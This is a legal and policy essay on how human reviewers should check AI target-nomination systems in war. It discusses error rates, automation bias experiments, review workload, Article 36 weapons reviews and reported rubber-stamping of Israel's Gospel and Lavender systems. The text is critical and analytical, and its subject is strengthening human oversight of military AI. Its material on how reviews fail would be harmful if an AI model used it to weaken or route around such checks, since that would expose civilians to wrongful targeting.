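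Wolf's first precaution at this stage is to measure the rate of false positives, meaning civilians whom the software wrongly nominates. The reviewer has to ask which rate is meant, because Wolf uses the term for both the share of civilians who are listed and the share of the list that is wrong. In a town of 99,000 civilians and 1,000 fighters, a system that wrongly nominates 1% of the civilians and finds 90% of the fighters lists 990 civilians and 900 fighters. Its maker could truthfully advertise an error rate of 1%, although more than half the people on the list are civilians. A reviewer needs to know the share of the list that is wrong, preferably measured on recent cases in the same conflict.

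The origin of the training data matters for a similar reason. If the fighters in the data came mostly from one ethnic group, the software may have learned to treat that group's appearance or dress as a sign that someone is a fighter. If an army then used the system in a region where the civilians belong to the same group, it would get many more false nominations.

Mistakes at the last stage can be simple, as when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after mistaking it for another building. Software can also separate classification from location by days, whereas a soldier who sees an enemy uniform does both at a glance. A system might put a man on a list on Monday and locate his phone on Friday, by which time his brother may be carrying it. If the staff are 90% sure that the man is a fighter and 90% sure that he is the person at the address, they are only about 81% sure of both,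 assuming that the two errors are unrelated. The reviewer needs to know how and when the system found the location. The precaution is to confirm the location by a second method shortly before the attack.

### Harm, means and advantage

Once the staff have verified the target, the reviewer turns to the harm estimate. The figure of two deaths was based on the workshop being empty, so she needs to know when it was last photographed and why the staff think nobody slept there. She also needs to know whether the estimate includes harm from the rockets exploding. In a 2024 post on the ICRC's blog, Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, suggested that software could gather information about the presence of civilians from open online sources. A local appeal for blankets for the families in the workshop would have been enough to show that people were there.

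Article 57 also requires planners to look for a less harmful way of attacking. A system can rank only the options it considered, so the reviewer should ask what is missing from the list, such as another night, a warning or an attack on the depot in the quarry. Even an accurate output can lead planners to the more harmful option. Wolf makes this point about software that alerts operators when a wanted man reaches home. The alert may be correct, but attacking him there is likely to kill his family as well, which raises the separate duty to minimise incidental harm.

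The commander then weighs the remaining expected harm against the military advantage. A reviewer often cannot show that this judgement is right, but can check whether the commander counted all the harm the staff expected and whether the advantage comes from destroying this warehouse. The reviewer can also ask what the advantage would be if half the rockets had already been moved.

Approval does not end the duty to check. Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must still call off a strike if it "becomes apparent" that it would be unlawful. This works only if someone is still watching the target and can reach a person able to stop the attack. The Australian scholar Ian Henderson suggests that the duty then falls on anyone in effective control of the attack. For a bomb that flies to stored coordinates, the people in control may be a crew who cannot see the target.

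The commander can deal with this in advance by stating which facts would cancel the approval. For example, the strike might have to wait unless a picture of the workshop less than six hours old shows it empty. A picture that recent would probably have shown signs of the families. Software could also compare new images with the ones used for the approval and alert the duty officer to any difference.

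### Analyst, legal adviser and commander

The analyst establishes the facts and reports how certain they are, including what she looked for and did not find. The legal adviser checks that the staff have applied the right test to those facts, for instance that they have treated remaining doubt as the law requires. Article 82 of the Protocol obliges states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. The commander, not the adviser, makes the decision and is accountable for it.

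A commander cannot personally re-examine every image, so the review consists largely of finding out who examined what. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April but did not publish. Under the revised doctrine, commanders are explicitly responsible for priorities, effects, timing and compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool their staff use.

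This division of labour fails when each person relies on the others. The analyst may accept a nomination because the score is high, and the legal adviser may assume that the analyst has verified it. The commander then sees a score and two signatures, which look like three separate opinions but all depend on one output. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, warn that such over-reliance can turn the human into a "passive approver". One remedy is for each person to sign a specific statement, such as "I have seen the images of 3 May and 5 May, and none of the inside", which tells the commander more than a tick does.

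### What makes a check independent

The value of a human check depends on the share of the software's mistakes it catches, which Wolf calls the detection rate. If 20 out of 100 nominations are wrong, a reviewer who catches a quarter of the mistakes leaves 15 civilians on the list, while one who catches three-quarters leaves five. Reviewers also reject some real targets, which an army will count as a drawback. Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch errors, but the conditions of the check limit what even a careful reviewer could find.

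The reviewer needs a source that the system did not use. If the software relied on intercepted calls, an analyst who rereads the transcripts may discover a misunderstanding, but she is unlikely to discover that the enemy staged the calls, because she is reading the same false evidence. Wolf distinguishes this kind of check, which amounts to asking "Does this look right?", from one that applies a feature the system never considered. Zhou and Greipl likewise want users to be able to compare an output with data from another source. Software can do part of this work. NDTV reports that some targeting experts hope for automatic comparisons with public sites such as Google Maps, which might flag a school beside a naval base, such as the one at Minab in Iran.

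The age of the data matters as much as its source. A recommendation made this morning may rely on a picture taken last week. An army could set a different age limit for each fact based on how quickly it changes, such as months for the warehouse walls, days for the rockets, and hours for the people next door.

A score also leaves out the reasons against the recommendation. In one of Wolf's examples, a person with nine incriminating features has a 90% chance of being a fighter, but a tenth feature, being a woman, reduces the chance to 0.1%. A reviewer who sees only the supporting facts cannot find the one that can outweigh them all. Someone on the staff should be assigned to look for an innocent explanation, for example by checking whether a wholesaler still rents the warehouse.

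Finally, the reviewer needs the time to use all this and the authority to refuse. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues that people must keep the power to question or override a recommendation, particularly when time is short. That power is weak if approval takes one click while refusal takes a written justification, or if superiors judge a shift by the number of targets it approves.

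### What is feasible when the software sets the pace

The law requires only feasible precautions, usually defined as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf goes further and treats a precaution as feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Suppose a delay halves a system's error rate. If the system was wrong two times in ten, the delay would spare twenty civilians in every two hundred nominations. If it was wrong one time in a hundred, the delay would spare one. The same delay might therefore be compulsory for the first system and optional for the second.

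The Protocol does not explicitly state this balance. A drawback of the balance is that it brings verification close to the proportionality rule, so an army could cite military disadvantage as a reason to skip a check it was able to make.

Armies are most likely to cite lack of time as the obstacle to careful checks, but the targeting system itself may have created the shortage. Five analysts who each work ten hours a day have 3,000 minutes between them, which allows half an hour for each of 100 daily nominations but only three minutes for each of 1,000. That shortage comes from the number of nominations, not from anything the enemy has done. When a rocket launcher is about to fire, however, a minute may be all that anyone has, and a rough check may be the only feasible one.

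An army could reply that longer checks would keep it from attacking hundreds of real targets, and under Wolf's test it may count that as a loss. The size of the loss depends on the baseline. If the army measures it against the software's top speed, each faster version reduces the checking that the law requires, although the danger to each civilian is the same. If the baseline is instead the pace at which its staff can review properly, the extra nominations are only delayed until staff can review them.

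The second baseline fits Wolf's own framework better, because planners must also take precautions when they choose the method of classification. An officer who chose the system, set a low threshold and put five people in the room is responsible for the three minutes. That officer can raise the threshold, add staff or limit the number of nominations per shift. Delay is still dangerous when rockets are landing on a road, but the commander can weigh that danger for the particular target rather than for the whole list.

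*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) lists speed, along with cognitive bias and system error, among the things that can distort oversight. According to the revised US doctrine, AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations", but the military should also "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An army that wanted both speed and oversight would need a limit on how many target nominations one reviewer may handle, and NDTV's account of the doctrine mentions none.

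### How a recommendation shapes legal reasoning

Even with enough time and recent images, a commander may start from the software's answer. Taylor Woodcock argues that this can change the legal reasoning. Woodcock sees applying the law as a shared practice, in which a commander decides which facts matter under a rule and gives reasons that other officers and lawyers may accept or reject. Proportionality relies on this practice more than most rules do, because it is an open standard rather than a fixed threshold such as a speed limit.

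Woodcock finds AI systems unfit to recommend whether an attack is proportionate. Like Dorsey, Woodcock thinks arithmetic cannot replace a judgement about a particular attack, and adds that a trained program only compares the attack with patterns in earlier data. The judgement also involves the value of human life, which Woodcock thinks a machine cannot appreciate because it is neither sentient nor mortal.

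The other kind of system only supplies information, and it may matter more, because armies already rely on such systems. Software that reports how many civilians are in an area has to distinguish civilians from fighters. If it learned from old cases in which analysts treated men of a certain age as fighters, it may not count the fathers in the workshop as civilians. The commander would then weigh the military advantage against a civilian count that excludes them, without knowing that anyone had made a legal judgement about them. Woodcock expects commanders to have a basic understanding of how the software works, an explanation of the particular output and a justification for how they used it, but does not demand a full technical account.

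Zhou and Greipl share some of these concerns and warn that the human may end up approving the software's recommendations without scrutiny. But they also think software could improve precautions. It could suggest weapons that reduce incidental harm, recognise protective emblems, or help engineers map how a town's infrastructure connects, so that planners can foresee which homes would lose water after a strike. They add that armies have so far invested little in tools made specifically to protect civilians.

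Wolf gives another reason for using software. Software does not inevitably produce more false positives than the human method. If tests showed that it made fewer mistakes without unacceptable drawbacks, the duty to verify would favour using it. Human staff also influence the commander, since every briefing leaves something out.

These benefits come mostly from systems that supply facts or raise objections, and Woodcock's criticism is most persuasive against systems that give the verdict. An army could therefore use software mainly to challenge planned attacks, and hide any recommendation until the commander has written down the expected harm and advantage. Mistaken warnings cause delay, which is less serious than the deaths that mistaken reassurance can cause. However, officers who are used to warnings may read the absence of one as clearance. Software also cannot fix unlawful targeting rules,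 and Zhou and Greipl point out that it may only spread the resulting harm faster and more widely.

### Reviewing the system itself

These checks all concern one output at a time, while Article 36 of the Protocol covers the system as a whole. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine, before the system goes into service, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A system that passes this legal review can still nominate the wrong building, so the review cannot replace the analyst's check. It can give the analyst information she needs for that check, such as tested error rates and the test conditions.

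Whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems is disputed. Those who say it does not start from its wording, arguing that a program that displays a target nomination injures nobody and that a human decides whether to act on it. If software that only informs an attack counts as a means of warfare, they argue, a map or a weather forecast might count too.

Assaad and Dorsey take the opposite view and treat decision-support systems as a type of weapon system. The phrase "method of warfare" gives them some support, because a system that determines which people an army examines, and how many each day, affects how that army fights. Zhou and Greipl take a middle position. They want reviews to cover such software when it forms part of a weapon or of the way an army expects to use one. For all other systems that contribute to decisions to use force, they ask states to consider a review "at a minimum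 as a matter of policy or good practice", which suggests they do not regard the wider legal duty as settled.

Assaad and Dorsey also say that Article 36 arguably reflects customary law and so binds states outside the Protocol. They do not expect a single review to be enough. They accept that Lavender and Gospel, the Israeli systems reportedly used in Gaza, could in principle have passed one, because the difficulty lies mainly in how an army uses such systems. Machine-learning systems and their purposes may also change after deployment. The American Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later used it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey argue that such a change calls for a new review.

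The dispute matters less under Wolf's reading of Article 57. If planners must measure the error rate and choose the classification features carefully, they already need many of the tests that an Article 36 review would involve. The review would still require those tests earlier, at the time of purchase, when a state can demand changes from the manufacturer or refuse to buy.

### Directive 3000.09

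According to NDTV, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to ensure that their design allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation, and campaigners want a stricter standard of meaningful human control.

The requirement applies to weapon systems. On an ordinary reading, it does not cover a separate program that shows an officer a warehouse as a possible target, although it would cover the same program inside a semi-autonomous weapon. A tool used in thousands of strikes could therefore avoid a review that a single new drone must pass. Blanchard and Bruun observe that the distinction between the two kinds of system can blur in practice, depending on how armies deploy them.

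The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in September at the latest, but no updated text appears to have been public by early October, so it is unclear whether the new version will cover decision support.

The unpublished targeting doctrine addresses such software. It describes current practice as humans initiating actions and forecasts a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for decisions made with AI but, according to NDTV, does not provide them. The newest public edition dates from 2018.

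## How often reviewers catch a system's mistakes

Under the revised US doctrine, staff should avoid over-relying on AI output, and researchers can measure how well people do this. Researchers call the problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer with this bias may act on a wrong recommendation, or may fail to act because the system raised no alert. Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, mostly in pilots and doctors. Experiments on military tasks are rare.

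### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants compared the wings and tail of an aircraft in a picture with a guide to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

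They looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough for participants to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easy rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easy rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

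The adjusted figures account for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds. On this measure, the cadets were clearly harder to mislead than the public. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

However, a low rate of switching does not mean that the cadets caught over 90% of the mistakes, because a participant who had already misidentified the aircraft could agree with the wrong advice and have no reason to switch. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, cadets given 100 wrong recommendations would start with 77 correct answers and give up about eight of them, so they would catch about 69 mistakes. The public would start with 52 correct answers and catch about 34 mistakes. These figures are rough, and the time limit probably made both groups less accurate, but they suggest that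 most of the cadets' advantage came from being better at recognising aircraft, and less of it from resisting wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting correct advice. They put it at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that training had not reduced it. The public's figure is doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, which should be about half of the rounds. But the 1,592 rounds they counted for the public are roughly all the easy rounds with AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, AI advice in four rounds out of nine). The 45% therefore seems to include people who correctly kept an answer that the advice had confirmed.

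The cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told it had "undergone extensive testing and training", but in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The public hardly reacted to the difference. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in real life it would be sensible to trust a tested system more. In the experiment, though, both advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets were relying on the description. An army that tells its analysts a system has passed its tests should expect them to challenge it less, even in conditions the tests did not cover.

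It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues credit military education and experience with AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their model gives little support to the role of experience with AI, since knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the model controlled for being at West Point. Selection and timing may also have contributed, since the cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

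### The nine-country experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the larger experiment that the public sample came from. The experiment gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to trust it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but too little to recognise its limits. The results matched this expectation. The probability that participants changed their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could leave military analysts more trusting of AI than no course.

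The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the curve shows how often people switched, and half of the advice was right. Someone who switches 25% of the time may be correcting mistakes. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who are guessing do no worse by following advice that is right half the time, so much of the switching may have been harmless. Participants seemed to have some sense of their own ability, since those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, while those who got every one right switched 18% of the time. Harder rounds also raised the switching rate by about three percentage points.

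### Experience, workload, time and order

Professionals also follow mistaken automated advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study of pilots in a simulated engine fire. When an automated checklist included an instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning, 75% did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

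Experience does not always help reviewers catch a system's mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists of all levels less accurate at reading mammograms, with the less experienced more likely to follow the suggestions. But in a 1998 study, experienced pilots were more likely than beginners to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged. A veteran analyst may therefore be good at rejecting a bad nomination but still fail to notice the families in the workshop if no alert appears. The West Point experiment could not test for this kind of oversight because participants could revise their answers only after receiving advice.

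According to research summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. It also tends to be stronger when users aren't told how confident the system is in each case. A system that shows recent pictures of the warehouse should therefore cause less bias than one that displays "strike". Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people also made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 200 sound nominations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

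*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts shifted their assessments about halfway towards the AI's, whether its suggestion improved their answer or made it worse. They shifted further when they were short of time.

Workload can also cause reviewers to miss a system's mistakes. When an operator has no time to verify anything, Jovchevski and colleagues call it wrongful use or misuse of the system rather than automation bias, since even an unbiased person would make the same errors. They give as an example the reviews of a few seconds reported in Gaza. On that view, the person to question about responsibility is whoever set the workload.

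Reviewers are also more easily swayed by the machine's answer if they see it first. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes a study in which people estimated a quantity after seeing an arbitrary number. Their estimates shifted further towards the number when they saw it before the background information than when they saw it afterwards. In the West Point experiment, participants always gave their own answer first, whereas an analyst normally starts with the system's nomination. The experiment therefore measured automation bias under conditions fairly favourable to the reviewer.

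*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* covers two simulations in which people identified threats and then heard a robot agree or disagree at random. The random feedback reduced their accuracy by about 20%, but they were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian than a judgement that someone was an enemy. The researchers suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm more than bad advice to hold fire. But these participants had already judged the person to be a civilian before the robot disagreed. An analyst who opens a file already marked "probable fighter" has made no such judgement, and so may not show the same resistance.

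### Do explanations help?

Experiments on civilian tasks give mixed results on whether people catch more of a system's mistakes when it explains each recommendation. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants used an AI model to help predict people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Some also saw a language model's written analysis, which made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how often they followed the AI model when it was wrong.

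Explanations seem to help more when reviewers have to think them through. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved decisions. Letting people question the system is less clearly useful. According to research summarised in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a conversation can lead to more appropriate reliance than a fixed explanation, but it can also produce over-reliance when the AI is wrong. An officer may drop a valid objection because a chatbot answers it fluently.

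In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Wood argues that armies expect too much of explanations. He thinks explanations mainly help engineers who design a system or investigate its faults. People who use the system in combat need to predict when it will work and when it will fail, and they can learn this without knowing why. He compares these users to the handler of a military dog, who cannot read its mind but knows from long training together when it is likely to misbehave. Wood can tell six kinds of sniffing apart in his own dog, but thinks a written guide to them would be of little use to a stranger.

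Wood also argues that explanations could do harm. A short one may leave out the factor that caused the error, while a full one may take too long to read. An explanation may also look convincing but be meaningless. He borrows an example in which an image classifier highlighted almost the same parts of a picture as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". Worse, commanders may treat explainability as a "check box" and assume that anyone can operate the system after general training, so that nobody learns its particular weaknesses.

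Wood's argument is strongest for weapons that act in seconds or without supervision, since nobody can read an explanation in time. It is weaker for a target such as a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow. If the explanation shows that the software relied on sightings of lorries at night and had no picture of the interior, the analyst knows which picture to ask for. An explanation that lists only the reasons in favour might reassure her instead.

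Wood's alternative also depends on feedback, which target reviewers often lack. A handler learns to predict a dog because he sees what it does next. An analyst who approves a nomination may never hear whether the building contained rockets, so years on the job would teach her little about the system's failures. She needs feedback from assessments after attacks or from test cases with known answers.

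In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Wood cites this as an example of poor teamwork between people and machines, and quotes an account that blames the crew's overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, along with a poor interface. Kahn and colleagues cite it as an example of algorithm aversion, because Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft and the crew rejected its output under stress. Experts can still disagree decades later about whether the crew trusted Aegis too much or too little, which suggests it would be hard to settle the same question for a single approved target.

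### A thousand recommendations

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the 900 sound ones and approve the other 855. The total number they approve then depends on how many of the 100 errors they catch.

| Errors caught | Recommendations rejected | Recommendations approved | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
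| 60 | 105 | 895 | 40 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 65 | 935 | 80 | 8.6% |
| No review | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |

Weak review lowers the share of wrong approvals only slightly, from 10% to 8.6%, and an officer has signed off on each of the 80 mistakes that get through.

At 20 seconds each, the 1,000 reviews take 5.6 hours, which one person could do in a shift. At 30 minutes each, they take 500 hours. If the longer reviews raised the number of errors caught from 20 to 60, each additional error caught would take about twelve hours of work. That is a lot for an army under fire, but it is worth spending to avoid targeting a family home by mistake. The extra time helps only if the analyst can consult a source that the software did not use.

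Better software would not automatically make civilians safer, because reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 40 wrong recommendations get through. If the manufacturer halves the errors to 50 but reviewers then catch only a fifth, 40 still get through.

### What these experiments cannot show

No experiment described above measured how often a trained targeting team catches errors in war. The West Point cadets are future officers, not intelligence analysts, and the task had two possible answers, one of which was plainly correct. An analyst looking at a warehouse has to decide how much doubt remains, and may never find out whether she was right. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds, which probably resemble targeting more closely, from their analysis of errors because a hidden feature made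 the advice impossible to verify.

The advice was also wrong half the time, far more often than any army would accept. People can become less careful when a system is consistently accurate, so participants might have been less alert if the advice had been wrong only one time in twenty. They worked alone, and nobody was trying to deceive them or waiting for a target list.

Some of these differences could favour real staff, who know their region and can ask a colleague or order another picture. Others, such as fatigue and pressure from superiors, would probably make their reviews worse. The net effect is unknown, so an army cannot take 8.3% as the expected failure rate of its officers. It can run such tests on its own analysts, using old cases from the same conflict and the system they use.

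### Remedies for weak review

Warning reviewers about automation bias is only a modest remedy by itself. The European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness is enough, because organisation and working conditions also cause the bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), which Kahn co-wrote, examines accidents with cars, aircraft and air defences, and likewise recommends changing training, design and procedures together. Jovchevski and colleagues propose "reflection machines", tools that add friction so that operators have to think before accepting a recommendation.

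In a blind first judgement, the reviewer records an opinion before seeing the system's answer. Evidence on the order of these steps supports the method, though the pathologists still moved halfway towards the AI after making their own assessment. The method also shows when a reviewer changed her mind, but *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if the two answers agree, nobody can tell whether she relied on the machine.

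Blind judgement is easy to arrange for a harm estimate but harder for a nomination, because an analyst asked to look at a particular warehouse can already tell that the system picked it. An army could mix nominated buildings with ordinary ones and ask the analyst what each is used for. That would add to her work, so it may be practical only for a sample of nominations or for the most dangerous attacks.

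**Planted errors.** The most direct way to measure the catch rate is for supervisors to insert recommendations they know to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. This also gives reviewers the feedback that Wood's handlers get from their dogs. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch six out of ten planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

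The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, because analysts will soon learn to spot obvious errors such as a hospital labelled as a barracks. Supervisors will find it hardest to imitate the mistakes they do not know the system makes. They must also make sure that no planted target can reach a crew, for example by running the test on a separate copy of the system. None of the experiments above tested this method on military staff, so the case for it rests more on logic than on evidence.

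An army can count how many recommendations each reviewer rejects without knowing which ones were wrong. In the example, careful reviewers reject 105 out of 1,000 and weak ones reject 65. If a system is known to be wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who has rejected none of its recommendations for a month is almost certainly not checking them.

The rejection rate is much less useful between the extremes. Someone who rejected 65 recommendations at random would catch only six or seven errors, and 10% of the approvals would still be wrong. A low rate may also be right if the system has improved. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is hard to prove because the correct decision is often unknown, and a low rejection rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. A low or falling rate is therefore a reason to re-examine a sample of approvals. A required rejection rate would work poorly,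 since a reviewer who had to reject 10% could meet the quota by discarding the most tedious files.

A cap on nominations per reviewer limits workload, which none of the other remedies can change. Supporters of decision support often expect the technology to reduce workload by itself. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI could take over technical detail and leave people more time for matters such as compliance with IHL, but adds that this would happen "in a perfect world". In an ICRC blog post, *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) fears that speed and scale will instead lead to "mass production targeting" in which the human merely presses a button. She offers no experimental data, but the arithmetic supports her concern, because an army that doesn't limit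 nominations can use all the time it saves on more targets.

The cap on nominations per analyst should be based on how long a proper check takes, and any nominations beyond it have to wait or go to extra staff. Commanders will object that some of those nominations are real threats, so they need a way to move an urgent target to the front of the queue. That is safer than shortening every check, because the commander has to choose the target and give a reason. Analysts who reach the cap also need permission to stop, without their superiors counting the unreviewed files against them.

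## Human review in Gaza and in the 2026 Iran war

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have both used software to help find targets, and both say that people made the decisions. Most of the evidence is secret, so it is much harder to establish how well those people checked the software. Officials have confirmed a few facts on the record, but much of the rest comes from unnamed sources, and the governments deny some of it.

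### The Gospel

Israel has confirmed that it uses software called the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew). Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, built it. The software searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that seem to belong to the enemy, and recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. The air force ran out of targets in the 2014 war, and in 2019 the military set up a target division to supply more.

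Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the armed forces until 2023, said publicly that this division produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, half of which Israel attacked, compared with 50 a year in Gaza before that. The first rate is 730 times the second, but it compares war with peacetime, and the division also had hundreds of staff. The Gospel itself reportedly supplied about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in those eleven days, or about 18 a day.

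The totals for the war that began in October 2023 are larger. The military said in early November that the division had identified more than 12,000 targets, and said in December that its forces had struck more than 22,000. It has not said how many of these targets the Gospel recommended.

After the 2021 fighting, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington research group, found that the Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded the intelligence that analysts examined and rejected. Without rejected cases, a program has little chance to learn how a rocket store differs from a wholesaler's warehouse, and engineers lack the examples they need to measure how often it nominates harmless buildings. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since corrected this, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

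### Lavender

Lavender reportedly listed people, while the Gospel recommended buildings. Nearly everything known about Lavender comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The Guardian received the same testimony.

According to the officers, Lavender rated people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 men. The military approved its wide use after staff checked a sample and found that about 90% of the names were right. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men were not fighters.

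Lavender's accuracy in the sample may not have held in later use. One officer said that the number of names depended on where staff set the threshold, and a lower threshold normally brings in a larger share of mistakes. The size of the sample, its date and the definition of a fighter are not public. The officers also said that Lavender sometimes picked out police and civil defence workers, relatives of fighters, and men who shared a name and nickname with a fighter.

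One officer said of the human check, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage." He reviewed dozens of targets a day and felt that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The officers said they mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting units.

Such a check would catch hardly any of the errors the officers described. Suppose ten names in a hundred are wrong, nine of them men's and one a woman's. The reviewer removes the woman but approves the nine men, who may be policemen or militants' cousins or namesakes, so the share of wrong names falls only from 10% to 9.1%. The phrase "at this stage" leaves open whether someone else looked more carefully earlier or later, but the officers described a process that commanders had shortened to meet demand for targets. One officer defended the practice, saying it made sense in wartime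 to accept the software's margin of error rather than use staff time on a junior militant.

The officers said that the military allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter in the first weeks of the war, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. By their account, these numbers worked more like permission than the American cut-off values did. Setting the same allowance for every junior fighter also means treating each one's death as having the same military value, although one may be repairing a rocket launcher and another may have no current task.

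The estimate that staff compared with this limit was also rough. The officers said that software reduced a building's usual number of residents by the proportion of people thought to have left the neighbourhood. A senior Israeli military source, also unnamed, told reporters that an algorithm measured how many civilians remained and displayed the result as green, yellow or red. He called the measurement very accurate.

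Because this estimate is based on usual occupancy, it would miss displaced people who had moved into a building. If a building has 20 usual residents and half the neighbourhood's population has left, the software counts ten people, which is within a limit of 15. But if all 20 stayed and two families of six joined them, 32 people are inside. Someone watching the building could discover this, but the officers said that the military had stopped checking homes this way to save time.

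They also said that a program called "Where's Daddy?" reported when a listed man had gone home, and that crews often attacked junior fighters there with unguided bombs. Wolf warns about this situation, in which a correct alert leads planners to attack a man when his family is likely to be with him.

### The Israeli reply

The Israeli military called some of the officers' claims baseless and said that others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law.

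| Question | Unnamed officers | Israeli military, on the record |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A system that marks suspected fighters for attack | A database for comparing intelligence sources, and not a list of people approved for attack |
| Does software identify fighters? | Yes, and analysts mostly accepted its answer | No system identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one |
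| What does the analyst do? | Spends about 20 seconds on each name | Must examine each target independently, under directives that go beyond the law's requirements |
| How many civilian deaths are allowed? | A fixed number for each rank | Staff assess each strike individually, and Israel does not attack if it expects excessive harm |
| Do lawyers take part? | A legal adviser signed off on targets in earlier wars, but the process became much faster after 7 October 2023 | Legal advisers take part in planning strikes |

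The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. The military mostly described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did on their shifts, which may have differed. The six officers' testimony is detailed and consistent on the main points, but it is too limited to show how every unit worked or how long the practice lasted.

Whether Lavender is a "database" matters less than the independent examination, on which the Israeli reply depends. A database can rank people by how suspicious they look, and an analyst can treat the highest-ranked names as a target list. An analyst who spent 20 seconds on an examination could not have read a man's messages, checked who now used his phone, or looked for an innocent explanation.

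If the officers are right, the military tested a sample before it adopted the system, confirmed the target's sex and compared a harm estimate with a limit. But it skipped or shortened the comparison with an independent source, the look at the house before the strike and the legal adviser's approval.

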